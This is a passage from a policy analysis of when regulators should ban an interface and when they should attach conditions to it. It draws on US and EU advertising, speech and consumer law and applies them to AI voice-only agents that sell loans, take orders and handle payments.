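| Delay | An action is irreversible once complete, and people tend to notice mistakes soon | It slows everyone down, and a deceived person may not cancel in time |
| Licence | There are few providers, and their honesty matters more than the design | Criminals operate without one |
| Shifting the loss to the provider | The provider can spot the problem better than the user, and money can repair the harm | It may not prevent rare disasters |

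The choice between a ban and a condition of access depends on how well the control works. Let *B* be the yearly benefit people would lose by switching to the next best interface, *C* the yearly cost of running and inspecting the control, *H* the yearly harm without it, and *e* the share of that harm it prevents. If a ban would end the harm completely, a condition is better when *B* is greater than *C* + (1 − *e*) × *H*.

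Suppose *B* is €50 million, *C* is €5 million and *H* is €200 million. The control then has to prevent at least 77.5% of the harm to justify keeping the interface open. At 90%, society is €25 million a year better off with the condition than with a ban, and at 70% it is €15 million worse off. In practice some harm moves elsewhere after a ban, which makes a condition more attractive. For remotely created checks in telephone sales, the FTC believed that *B* was close to zero, so allowing them would have been hard to justify even with a good control. Fast access to exchanges was worth much more to its users, and brokers could install a filter.

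A cap limits the loss to roughly the permitted rate multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice. If a payment service has a limit of €100 a day and its customers check their accounts once a week, each could lose about €700. Caps work well with a condition of access because they still protect people when the main control fails in an unexpected way. A limit that automatically stopped Knight's router would have provided this protection.

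Delay helps with payments that nobody can reverse. A 2009 settlement with the FTC requires the transfer company MoneyGram to cancel a transfer if the customer reports fraud before the recipient collects the cash. This right helps little when the recipient can collect within minutes, but it would help much more if the recipient had to wait a day. The wait would also delay money that relatives send in an emergency, so a regulator might apply it only to first payments to a new recipient.

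Licensing worked in the stock market because exchanges accept orders only from their members. A registry of telemarketers, which one commenter proposed to the FTC, would have been easier to evade. The FTC also thought the registry would burden the many honest sellers who had never used the disputed payment methods.

Making providers bear the loss gives them a reason to look for fraud that currently earns them fees. The FTC alleged that 131 of MoneyGram's more than 1,200 agents accounted for over 95% of the fraud complaints it received in 2008 about transfers to Canada. If MoneyGram had been required to refund those victims, it would have had a strong reason to investigate those 131 agents. Consumer groups wanted the FTC to make payment companies liable even when they didn't know about the fraud, but it declined. Britain went further in October 2024 and began requiring banks to refund most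 victims tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000.

Knight's case suggests a limit to this approach. Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent it, yet it did not ask a second technician to check the servers. Companies learn more readily from frequent small losses, such as card fraud, than from the possibility of a disaster they have never had. Where one failure could be ruinous, a regulator should require a working control in advance, even if the provider would pay for the damage.

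## Check whether the law allows a whole medium to be closed

Even a ban that would do more good than harm can fail in court. The regulator needs legal power to impose it, and if people use the medium to speak, the right to free speech limits that power. The United States banned cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1971, and the courts upheld the ban. Later decisions have made a similar ban much harder to defend.

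### Cigarettes leave the air

Congress first required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965. Commercials did not need one, but under the *fairness doctrine*, a station that aired one side of a controversial public issue had to give time to the other. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, extended this duty to cigarette commercials in *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967). A year later, in *Banzhaf*, the U.S. Court of Appeals in Washington agreed that stations carrying the commercials had to give significant time to the case against smoking.

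Tobacco commercials mostly persuaded smokers to change brands, so a company that stopped advertising alone risked losing customers to its rivals. But every commercial led to more anti-smoking messages. In 1969 the FCC proposed banning the commercials. The industry then offered to withdraw them if Congress exempted the companies from antitrust law so that they could agree to stop together. Congress instead banned cigarette advertising on "any medium of electronic communication" regulated by the FCC, starting in January 1971.

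In *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), six radio companies challenged the US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, arguing partly that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them, two to one. The majority held that advertising had less protection than other speech, and that the stations had lost only revenue because they could still broadcast their own views on smoking.

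The companies also complained that Congress had treated broadcasters and newspapers differently without good reason. The majority found two reasons. The first was that a small child can understand a commercial but not a printed advertisement, and that people hear broadcasts without choosing to but must choose to read. The second was that broadcasters use public airwaves under a licence. The court held it was enough that Congress could reasonably have thought the ban would work, and did not ask for proof. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972.

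Judge Skelly Wright dissented, arguing that Congress could require warnings, remove deceptive claims or guarantee time for replies, but could not end the debate about smoking. In his view, the state may silence speech to protect innocent bystanders, but not because listeners might be persuaded to harm themselves. Later evidence on second-hand smoke weakens his assumption that smokers harm only themselves. Under his distinction, a rule that protects bystanders would still be easier to defend than one that protects willing users.

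### Did the ban remove something useful?

Wright also argued that the ban had backfired, because most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared along with the commercials. He cited these figures from the Department of Agriculture:

| Year | Cigarettes smoked in the US (billions) | Change | On the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 549.2 | | Commercials, few replies |
| 1968 | 545.7 | −0.6% | Commercials, with replies increasing late in the year |
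| 1969 | 528.9 | −3.1% | Both |
| 1970 | 536.4 | +1.4% | Both |
| 1971 (projected) | 546.0 | +1.8% | No commercials, few replies |

However, Wright dated the ban to January 1970, a year too early. Consumption rose by 17.1 billion cigarettes between 1969 and 1971, and 7.5 billion of that increase came while both the commercials and the replies were still on air. The department noted that consumption per person had fallen for four years and was only then levelling off, so population growth explains much of the rise in the total.

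Statistical studies support a weaker version of Wright's argument. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking by much more than cigarette advertising had increased it. In 2000 Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking, while partial bans had little or no effect. One likely reason is that companies shift their advertising to media the ban doesn't cover. American tobacco companies moved their budgets to newspapers and magazines, which had no duty to print a reply.

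Congress could have kept the messages by requiring stations to continue broadcasting them or tobacco companies to pay for them. Before closing a medium, a regulator should therefore list the protections that exist only because the medium is open and decide how to replace them.

### Listeners who miss the warning

On a Tuesday afternoon in October 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played the comedian George Carlin's 12-minute monologue about words nobody could say on the air. The station warned listeners beforehand that some might find the language offensive. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a man who had heard the broadcast while driving with his young son complained to the FCC. The FCC found the broadcast indecent and put a note on the station's licence file, but imposed no penalty.

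In *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's order by five votes to four and gave two reasons for treating broadcasting differently. First, people tune in and out all the time, so a warning at the start cannot fully protect them. The court compared switching off after hearing the offensive words to running away after the first blow of an assault. Second, broadcasts reach children who are too young to read, and a station cannot turn them away as a bookshop can.

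The decision left the medium open. The FCC wanted stations to move such material to hours when few children were listening, and the court stressed that its ruling was narrow. It left some situations undecided, including a two-way radio conversation between a taxi driver and a dispatcher, which is more like a voice agent than a broadcast is.

Eleven years later, in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend *Pacifica* to the telephone. It struck down Congress's ban on indecent recorded messages that callers paid to hear, because callers have to take deliberate steps to hear a message. The FCC had already written rules for screening out children, and there was no evidence that children would have got round them. Congress had made no findings ruling out such narrower measures.

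An owner who asks a smart speaker to recommend a mattress is like the caller in *Sable*, because the owner bought the device and started the conversation. A guest who walks in during the answer, after the speaker has disclosed that a mattress company paid for the recommendation, is more like the man in the car in *Pacifica*. That case is most relevant to devices that speak without being asked in rooms where people come and go.

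Even then, *Pacifica* gives only limited support for a ban. A broadcaster can't undo the harm of an offensive word once someone has heard it, but a guest who missed a disclosure is unharmed until somebody buys the mattress. The device can repeat the disclosure just before the purchase or whenever it detects a new voice, whereas a radio station in 1973 couldn't tell who had just tuned in. A rule requiring repetition would therefore deal with most of the problem.

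### A deception with no workable remedy

The FTC's inquiry into children's television began with stronger evidence that disclosure could not work. In 1978 the agency proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at, or seen by, large numbers of children too young to understand what advertising is for. For older children, it proposed to ban advertisements for the sugary foods worst for teeth and to require health messages alongside those for other sugary foods.

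At the time, children saw at least 20,000 television commercials a year. Tracy Westen, who ran the inquiry, recalls psychologists saying that some children aged three to five believed the characters lived inside the television set (Westen 2006, *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*). In 1981 the FTC's staff concluded that children aged six and under could not understand or evaluate the persuasive purpose of a commercial. A disclosure would not help these children, because they would not understand a notice about an advertisement without understanding what an advertisement is.

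The FTC staff nevertheless recommended ending the inquiry without a rule, because young children were not a separate television audience. Howard Beales, who later ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gives the audience figures in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*.

| Ban applies if young children are at least | Network programmes affected | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 30% of the audience | One, *Captain Kangaroo* | Almost no effect |
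| 20% of the audience | 24, mostly on weekend mornings | Up to 80% of the audience is older, and only 13% of young children's viewing is on weekend mornings |

Other definitions failed too. According to Westen, a ban based on the programmes most popular with young children would have covered the sitcom *I Love Lucy* and missed the Saturday cartoons. The staff could not agree on how to tell whether an advertisement was "aimed at" young children. Since advertising paid for children's programmes, a ban would also have taken the most money from the broadcasters who served young children best. Under the proposal on sugary foods, a rule based on tooth decay might have banned advertisements for raisins, which stick to the teeth, but allowed them for soft drinks, which do not.

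Politics also helped to end the inquiry. Opponents raised $16 million, equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget. Congress let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980 and barred it from basing a children's advertising rule on unfairness, one of its two main legal grounds. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation* (1982), Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman when the inquiry began, said sarcastically that the agency had found a remedy to be beyond its "creative imagination". Westen thinks politics was the main reason the inquiry ended, while Beales sees the political reaction as a response to an overreaching proposal. Both accept that the audience figures made the ban very hard to draft.

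A medium's inability to carry a safeguard is therefore not enough to justify a ban. The regulator must also be able to separate the people the safeguard fails to protect from everyone else. This may be easier with an AI device than with television, because the device serves one household and can give a child a different service from an adult. But if the device can reliably tell children from adults, a court will ask why the regulator did not require it to do so instead of banning it.

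### Messages nobody can notice

The FTC's argument about children drew on earlier concern about subliminal advertising, which is supposed to influence people through words or images too brief or faint to notice. Regulators had treated it as deceptive because it bypassed people's ability to judge what they were told. Westen's staff reasoned that an advertisement also bypasses the judgment of a child who cannot recognise it as one.

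A subliminal message is the clearest example of a form that cannot carry a disclosure. A notice at the start of a film could warn viewers that it contained hidden messages, but they still could not spot a message when it appeared or decide whether to believe it. Making the messages noticeable would solve this problem, but they would no longer be subliminal.

The scare over subliminal advertising began with a hoax. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing messages on a cinema screen had increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola, but he later admitted that he had too little data to support this. Regulators banned the technique anyway. The FCC declared it contrary to the public interest in 1974, after a commercial for a children's game flashed the words "Get it". Britain's Communications Act 2003 requires the broadcasting regulator to keep out techniques that influence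 people's minds without their being fully aware of it, and EU law bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. These bans are easy to defend despite the weak evidence of harm, because an audience loses nothing useful when a message it could not perceive is removed.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet three further conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

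A broadcaster can break the British rule with a single hidden image that influences nobody. An authority enforcing Article 5 has to prove much more, and the people affected cannot help prove it because they noticed nothing. The EU's wording has the advantage that it does not ban harmless uses or close an interface because somebody might misuse it. The Act's preamble mentions virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces as technologies that could make such manipulation easier, but Article 5 bans neither.

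### American limits on closing a medium

The *Capital Broadcasting* majority could treat advertising as weakly protected because the Supreme Court had not yet said otherwise. It did so in 1976, when it struck down a Virginia ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. Since *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about advertising by electricity companies, courts have usually tested restrictions on commercial speech in four steps:

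1. Is the speech lawful and not misleading? If it is not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

The first step could help a regulator because the court lets governments prohibit advertising that tends to mislead people more than it informs them. An order button that hides a changing price might fit that description, but a voice agent that states the price correctly would not, even if it handles long terms badly. To prohibit the voice agent, the regulator would have to satisfy the other steps, and several advertising bans that Beales describes failed them.

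| Case | Restriction | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| *44 Liquormart* (1996) | Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices | The state had no evidence that it would significantly reduce drinking |
| *Lorillard* (2001) | Massachusetts' ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds | It kept too much truthful information from adults |
| *Lorillard* (2001) | A ban on placing tobacco advertisements below five feet in shops near schools | It did little to protect children, who can look up |
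| *Western States* (2002) | A federal ban on advertising drugs that pharmacists mix for individual patients | The government could have limited production or sales instead |

Beales doubts that the cigarette ban would pass this test today. Courts might still treat broadcasting as a special case because its frequencies are scarce, it has long been regulated and it reaches into the home. But the Supreme Court refused in 1997 to apply those reasons to the internet, which is how most AI agents reach their users.

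A ban that covers more than advertising may also be unlawful if it closes an entire medium. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a Missouri suburb had banned most signs at people's homes to reduce clutter. Margaret Gilleo put a small sign in her window that read "For Peace in the Gulf". The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for her, out of concern that closing an entire medium can suppress too much speech, even if the law treats every viewpoint alike. The court did not accept leaflets or newspaper advertisements as adequate substitutes, because a sign at home is cheap and lets neighbours see who is speaking in a way that they do not. It suggested that the city could control clutter by more moderate means.

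Under *Ladue*, a regulator has to ask what an interface lets people do that they cannot easily do elsewhere. For most customers, a web page is a good substitute for a voice-only shopping agent, but it may be a poor one for customers who are blind or cannot read. A ban on all voice-only agents would also block services that give news or political information.

American law is more lenient about compulsory disclosures. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, governments have generally been able to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Requiring disclosures as a condition of access is therefore easier to defend legally than a ban.

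### Is a design, or an AI's answer, speech?

A regulator could avoid most of these tests if the banned feature were not speech. California won an early ruling of this kind on 5 August 2026, over a law that bars platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds", personalised from their past behaviour, without a parent's consent. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the law while Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenge it. He accepted that removing harmful posts expresses a value judgement. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests, because an algorithm can select cat videos by predicting that the user will watch them, without anyone at the company having to think cats are good.

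The strongest criticism in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) is that the Supreme Court left this question open in 2024 and Davila read too much into its silence. Another weakness of the mirror comparison is that a newspaper editor who prints whatever readers enjoy is still protected. Davila's ruling is also preliminary, and it would help less with a chatbot, because a chatbot writes its own sentences as well as ranking other people's.

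The best-known chatbot decision is equally tentative. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* reports that the case has settled. Other courts will have to address the question, since OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

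Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide which answers an AI may give. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a similar concern, that a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. These are good reasons to protect what chatbots say, but they apply less strongly to a rule about how a customer signs a loan, because that rule is the same whatever the chatbot says.

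A rule aimed at one kind of output is riskier. Minnesota has banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. The July 2026 article collected in Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny* condemns the tools but calls the ban far too broad. In September a judge ruled against xAI because it had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). Such a delay can lead a court to refuse an early order suspending a law, but it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

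A careful regulator should assume that courts will eventually protect at least some AI output and prepare findings that would satisfy *Central Hudson*. If the courts decide otherwise, the regulator will have lost only the time spent preparing them.

### Power to act

An agency also needs a statute that covers the ban. In 1995 the FDA proposed restricting tobacco sales and advertising to young people. A federal court in North Carolina ruled in 1997 that the agency could regulate tobacco but not its advertising, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA had no authority over tobacco products as they were usually sold. Congress granted that authority in 2009. The FDA's first ban on shock devices also failed because the statute did not then allow a ban limited to certain uses.

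Courts have since become stricter. In 2022 the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An old law can still cover new technology if its wording fits. The FCC, for example, applied a 1991 robocall law to AI voices. But a general power to prevent unfair practices is a weak basis for closing a whole interface. The FCC took a safer approach in 1969, when it published its proposed cigarette rule while Congress was reviewing the subject, and Congress enacted the ban itself.

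### Proportionality in the EU

EU law protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but allows proportionate limits on both. A limit must be suitable for a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. This test resembles *Central Hudson*, but EU judges usually give legislators more room on complex economic or technical questions and intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. They also expect a national ban to pursue its aim consistently. A country that bars AI from selling loans by telephone but lets human salespeople do so would have to explain the difference.

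A 1998 EU directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising, including on posters, parasols and ashtrays. The Court of Justice annulled it in 2000 because the EU had relied on its power to improve trade between member states, and banning advertisements on parasols did not improve that trade. A second, narrower directive covered media that cross borders more easily, such as newspapers, radio and the internet. The court upheld it in 2006 because its scope matched the EU's power over trade between member states.

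A member state that wants its own ban must usually notify the European Commission of the draft technical rule and wait at least three months. Courts will not enforce the rule if the state fails to notify it. The state also cannot add requirements in areas that EU law has fully harmonised, which include much of the information that traders must give consumers.

### Findings for a model ban

Suppose a legislature is considering this rule: "A lender must not conclude a consumer loan through an AI system that communicates with the borrower only by speech." The AI could still advertise loans, answer questions and quote rates. The rule prohibits only the last step, so the government can argue that the rule regulates how people make contracts and restricts speech only incidentally. The government could not make that argument for a ban on AI systems that "discuss loans by voice", which would also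 cover a charity's AI debt adviser.

| Finding needed | Evidence | How the ban could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers are harmed | Complaints, defaults and refunds compared with other channels | The evidence covers only a few dishonest lenders |
| Speech alone causes the harm | A randomised trial in which borrowers hear or read the same terms | People understand printed terms just as badly |
| AI makes a difference | The same trial with human agents | Human agents do no better, but remain legal |
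| The ban would reduce the harm | A pilot, or results from a place that already has the rule | Borrowers switch to worse loans |
| Nothing milder would be enough | Tests of written terms, repetition and a waiting period | One of these achieves the same result |
| Borrowers have a real alternative | Trials with blind borrowers and people who read poorly | They lose access to credit |
| The law gives the regulator this power | A statute that mentions the channel or clearly includes it | The agency relies on a general power over unfairness |

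The issue in the third row could invalidate the rule even if voice is a bad way to sell loans. If the problem is speech, the rule should cover human agents too. If it is a feature of AI, such as the ability to make thousands of persuasive calls at once, the legislature should regulate that feature instead.

The fifth finding would be the hardest to make. In the earlier example, making customers open a written notice before ordering raised the share who knew the price from 40% to 94%. If a trial with loans produced a similar result, a court would ask why the legislature had not required the notice. The legislature could still defend a ban if lenders routinely faked proof that borrowers had opened the notice, as some telephone sellers allegedly faked recordings of consent, but it would need to put evidence of this on record before passing the law. In *Sable*, the government insisted that only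 a total ban would work, but it lost because Congress had no findings showing that narrower measures would fail.

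## Apply the steps to voice-only agents

Many businesses now use AI agents that talk to customers by telephone or through a speaker. These agents call potential customers and book appointments for sales teams, give balances and block lost cards for banks, take repeat prescription requests for clinics, and arrange returns for shops. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also mention police telephone lines and banks' fraud hotlines. Most of these conversations commit the customer to very little. The difficult cases arise when a customer agrees aloud to a loan, an insurance policy or a large payment without seeing anything in writing.

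### Saying that the caller is an AI

Few people can reliably recognise an artificial voice. In an experiment published in 2025 by the psychologist Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 62% of real voices to be human, compared with 58% of voices cloned from real people and 41% of voices invented by software. The listeners heard short clips, and a long conversation would give them more clues, but synthetic voices have also improved since then.

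Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one. For phone calls, the European Commission expects a spoken statement at the start. A distinctive tone or the word "assistant" is not enough alone. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. Reminders will probably be needed in riskier conversations, such as those about insurance, health or financial advice. If a caller hands the phone to a relative, the relative should hear the disclosure too, so the agent has to notice the new voice.

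Providers need not tell people what is already obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its guidelines are not binding, though breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies it is whichever is lower.)

Speech can fully carry this safeguard, and may work better than text because a listener cannot skip the first sentence of a call.

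### Stating the terms

New EU rules for financial contracts made at a distance have applied since 19 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Directive on distance financial services contracts* (2023). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023) lists 23 kinds of information that a trader must normally provide before the customer is bound. On the telephone, if the customer explicitly agrees, the trader can give only five of them first:

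- who the trader is
- the main characteristics of the service
- the total price
- any other taxes or costs that might arise
- whether the customer can withdraw, and how.

The trader must provide the rest on a durable medium immediately after the contract is made, which is as late as Amazon's Dash Button notification arrived. To compensate, the directive gives the customer a right to withdraw without penalty within 14 days, or 30 for personal pensions. If the customer had less than a day to consider the information, the trader must also send a reminder of this right between one and seven days after the sale. A customer who receives the full terms on the day of the call therefore still has at least a week to withdraw when the reminder arrives.

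This is a reasonable compromise for a savings account. It does not work for foreign exchange, securities and other services whose price moves with the market. The directive gives customers no right to withdraw from those, so anyone who finds an unwelcome term in the written documents is already bound by it. Some of these services, along with consumer loans and mortgages, have their own EU rules, which take precedence. Where the directive applies, member states can impose stricter information requirements, so a country could require written terms before the customer commits.

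Privacy notices raise a similar problem for assistants without screens. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, held in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) that companies must still inform users. A company could send a link or an email, and should also explain the main points aloud in a form that users can replay. A 30-page policy covering email, shopping and social media as well as the assistant would not be concise enough in any medium.

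The EDPB also wrote that digital systems were "not yet fit for voice-only interactions", because almost all voice assistants relied on a companion screen. That reliance showed how companies built their products in 2021, but not what speech could do. The EDPB responded by telling companies to develop better spoken notices.

A voice-only agent can read out a short list of important terms, but a long contract needs a second channel that delivers it in writing. The written terms should arrive before the customer makes a commitment that is hard to undo.

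### Obtaining consent

A company may need consent before its agent calls someone, as well as before it sells them anything. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 requires the person's prior express consent for calls to mobile and home phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", apart from emergencies and some exemptions. In February 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the restrictions apply even if a live person controls the voice during the call.

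Robocalls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as calls with other artificial voices, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although some headlines announced that the FCC had made them illegal. The FCC's ruling therefore confirmed a condition of access, namely consent. It is also a form rule, because a person reading the same script in their own voice does not need that consent. The ruling does not affect an agent that only answers calls from customers.

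The FCC's ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal district courts do not have to follow the agency's interpretation of the TCPA. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) expects companies to challenge the AI ruling because a voice generated from a real person's might not be "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that companies still need consent. This is probably right for a fully automated agent, since speech made by software is artificial in the ordinary sense, regardless of the FCC's interpretation, but it is less clear for a human who speaks through a cloned voice.

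In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected another part of the FCC's rules, which requires written consent for sales calls that use an artificial voice. The court held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that people can give express consent orally or in writing, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The consumer law organisation NCLC replies in *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment* that the FCC had accepted a voice recording as written consent since 2012.

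The practical difference may be small, because the company has to prove consent in either case and owes $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if it broke the law knowingly. A careful company will therefore keep a recording even where the court no longer requires one.

A spoken "yes" can be enough to consent to a purchase under American law, which accepts an "electronic sound" as a signature. But a recording does not show who said it. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time. Spoken passwords are a poor solution because, as the EDPB notes, others can overhear them. For a €20 order, the seller can accept the uncertainty about who spoke and refund mistakes. For a large or irreversible payment, the customer should approve the amount and recipient through a second channel, such as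 a banking app or a card reader.

### Correcting what the agent misheard

Accents, background noise and ambiguous words can cause speech recognition errors. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Recognition has improved considerably since then, but the gap shows that an average error rate is not enough to judge a system, because it can hide differences between groups of speakers.

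An agent can repeat what it heard and ask the customer to confirm it. Suppose the agent mishears 2% of details and the customer catches 80% of those mistakes when the agent reads them back. Each detail then has a 0.4% chance of staying wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* details is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ.

| Conversation | Details | At least one error, without reading back | At least one error, after reading back |
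|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery order | 10 | 18% | 4% |
| Loan application | 60 | 70% | 21% |

Reading back works fairly well for the groceries, particularly if the customer can return them. For the loan, one customer in five would still have a mistake in the application, and customers would probably pay less attention by the sixtieth question. Customers also can't hear some errors, such as a misspelled surname, unless the agent spells it out. A written summary lets customers check everything at their own pace, so the company needs to provide one before it acts on a long or consequential form.

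### Leaving a record

The clearest American rule against relying on speech is in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023). The Act lets companies use electronic records instead of paper when another law requires them to inform consumers in writing. But an oral communication, or a recording of one, does not count as an electronic record for this purpose unless other law allows it. A lender required to provide written loan terms cannot do so by having an agent read them aloud or by emailing the recording afterwards.

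The rule applies to human callers as well as AI, however clearly they speak. People can still make contracts by voice, because many purchases do not require written disclosures.

The U.S. Code also requires companies to check that the second channel works. Before receiving records electronically, consumers must consent in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" they can open them. A spoken "yes" during a call would not show this, but a reply to a test email might. E-SIGN does not let even a written electronic record replace paper for a few notices, including warnings of eviction, water or power shutoffs, and the end of health insurance.

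In 2000, recordings were hard to search and most people had no convenient way to store them. Software can now transcribe a call in seconds, which weakens the original case for excluding recordings. But it also makes the rule easy to follow, since the company can send the transcript.

European law has a similar effect in financial services. The general definition of a durable medium appears to allow audio, but the European Parliament and Council also require information about financial contracts to be "easy to read", which an audio file alone would probably not satisfy. Consumers with disabilities can ask for an accessible format, which for some might be audio.

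Speech by itself therefore fails this safeguard, but for a simple purchase the written record can arrive after the call.

### Reaching a human

A customer can easily ask a voice agent for a person, but whether anyone answers depends on the company's staffing, not on the interface. A tester can ask for a person at random points in a call and record how many requests succeed and how long each takes.

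A directive of the European Parliament and Council gives consumers a right to human help before they conclude a financial contract with a trader that uses "online tools", and in justified cases afterwards. Its introduction mentions chatbots, automated financial advice "or similar means", and says the help should be free and available during the trader's business hours. A company could argue that a telephone agent is not an online tool, but excluding telephone agents would be odd, because a person who cannot see the terms needs an explanation at least as much as someone reading a website. National legislators could settle this by naming telephone agents in their own laws.

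### What people would lose if voice agents were banned

Some customers cannot use a web page, so for them it is not a safer alternative to a voice agent. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, 26% of adults in participating OECD countries scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, which means they can manage only short, simple texts. Pew Research Center surveys suggest that about one in ten American adults has no smartphone, and the share is higher among those over 65. Voice also helps people whose hands shake or who cannot hold a device.

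Many blind people can read a text message or a website with screen-reading software, so a written follow-up need not exclude them. But the software works badly on poorly designed pages, and people who lose their sight late in life may never learn to use it, while a telephone call requires no new skill.

AI can also improve these calls. An AI agent can answer at three in the morning, speak the customer's first language and explain the same term five times. Someone who is embarrassed about reading poorly may find it easier to ask a machine. If a ban covered only AI, these customers would go back to waiting for a human agent, who also has no screen to show the terms on and may explain them less well.

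This is a strong case against banning voice agents in general, but it does not justify offering only voice. Deaf people cannot use a service that has no text, and an agent may struggle to understand someone who stammers. The EDPB wrote that disabled people could "in theory" be the main beneficiaries of voice assistants, but that depends on whether the product works for them. Since June 2025, the EU's accessibility law has required online shops and consumer banks to make information about how their services work available through more than one sense.

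People who read poorly also need protection from bad contracts, and a written notice may not provide it. The agent could send the terms and then go through them aloud while the customer has them at hand. This might help good readers too, since viewers in the FDA's experiment on drug commercials remembered risks better when they heard and read them together.

### Medicare's exception for telephone appointments

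Medicare has a useful model for preferring one interface while allowing an exception. It normally expects remote appointments to use video. Since January 2025, it has also accepted audio-only appointments for any of its telehealth services if the patient is at home, the practitioner is able to use video, and the patient either cannot use video or does not consent to it. The practitioner marks the claim with a code for audio-only care. A similar exception had existed for mental health care since 2022.

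The exception depends on the patient's needs, not the provider's convenience. A clinic cannot save money by going without video equipment and then claim that telephone calls are its only option. Patients who refuse video do not have to prove a disability or explain that their home is too untidy to show. Not having to give a reason matters for voice agents because many people who read poorly would rather give up a service than admit it.

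A clinic that prefers telephone calls could still steer patients away from video by asking questions like "You don't need video, do you?" Inspectors can use the billing code to spot this. If 15% of remote appointments in a region are audio-only but one clinic reports 90%, an inspector can ask its patients what choice they had.

Medicare's rule concerns human practitioners, but the same structure would suit an AI that sells loans. The lender would have to offer written terms before a customer commits, and customers who could not or did not want to use them could choose an accessible alternative. The lender would record each exception, and a regulator could investigate any lender whose customers declined written terms unusually often.

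### Which uses to prohibit

The six safeguards lead to different rules for different uses.

| Use of a voice-only agent | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Appointments, balances and order tracking | Allow, with disclosure that it is an AI and access to a human |
| Cheap orders with free returns | Allow, with a spoken price, details read back and a written receipt afterwards |
| Insurance, long subscriptions and ordinary loans | Require written terms before commitment |
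| Large or irreversible payments | Require approval through a second channel |
| Financial products with no right to withdraw | Prohibit concluding the contract by speech alone |
| Notices of eviction or disconnection | Prohibit speech as the only form of notice |
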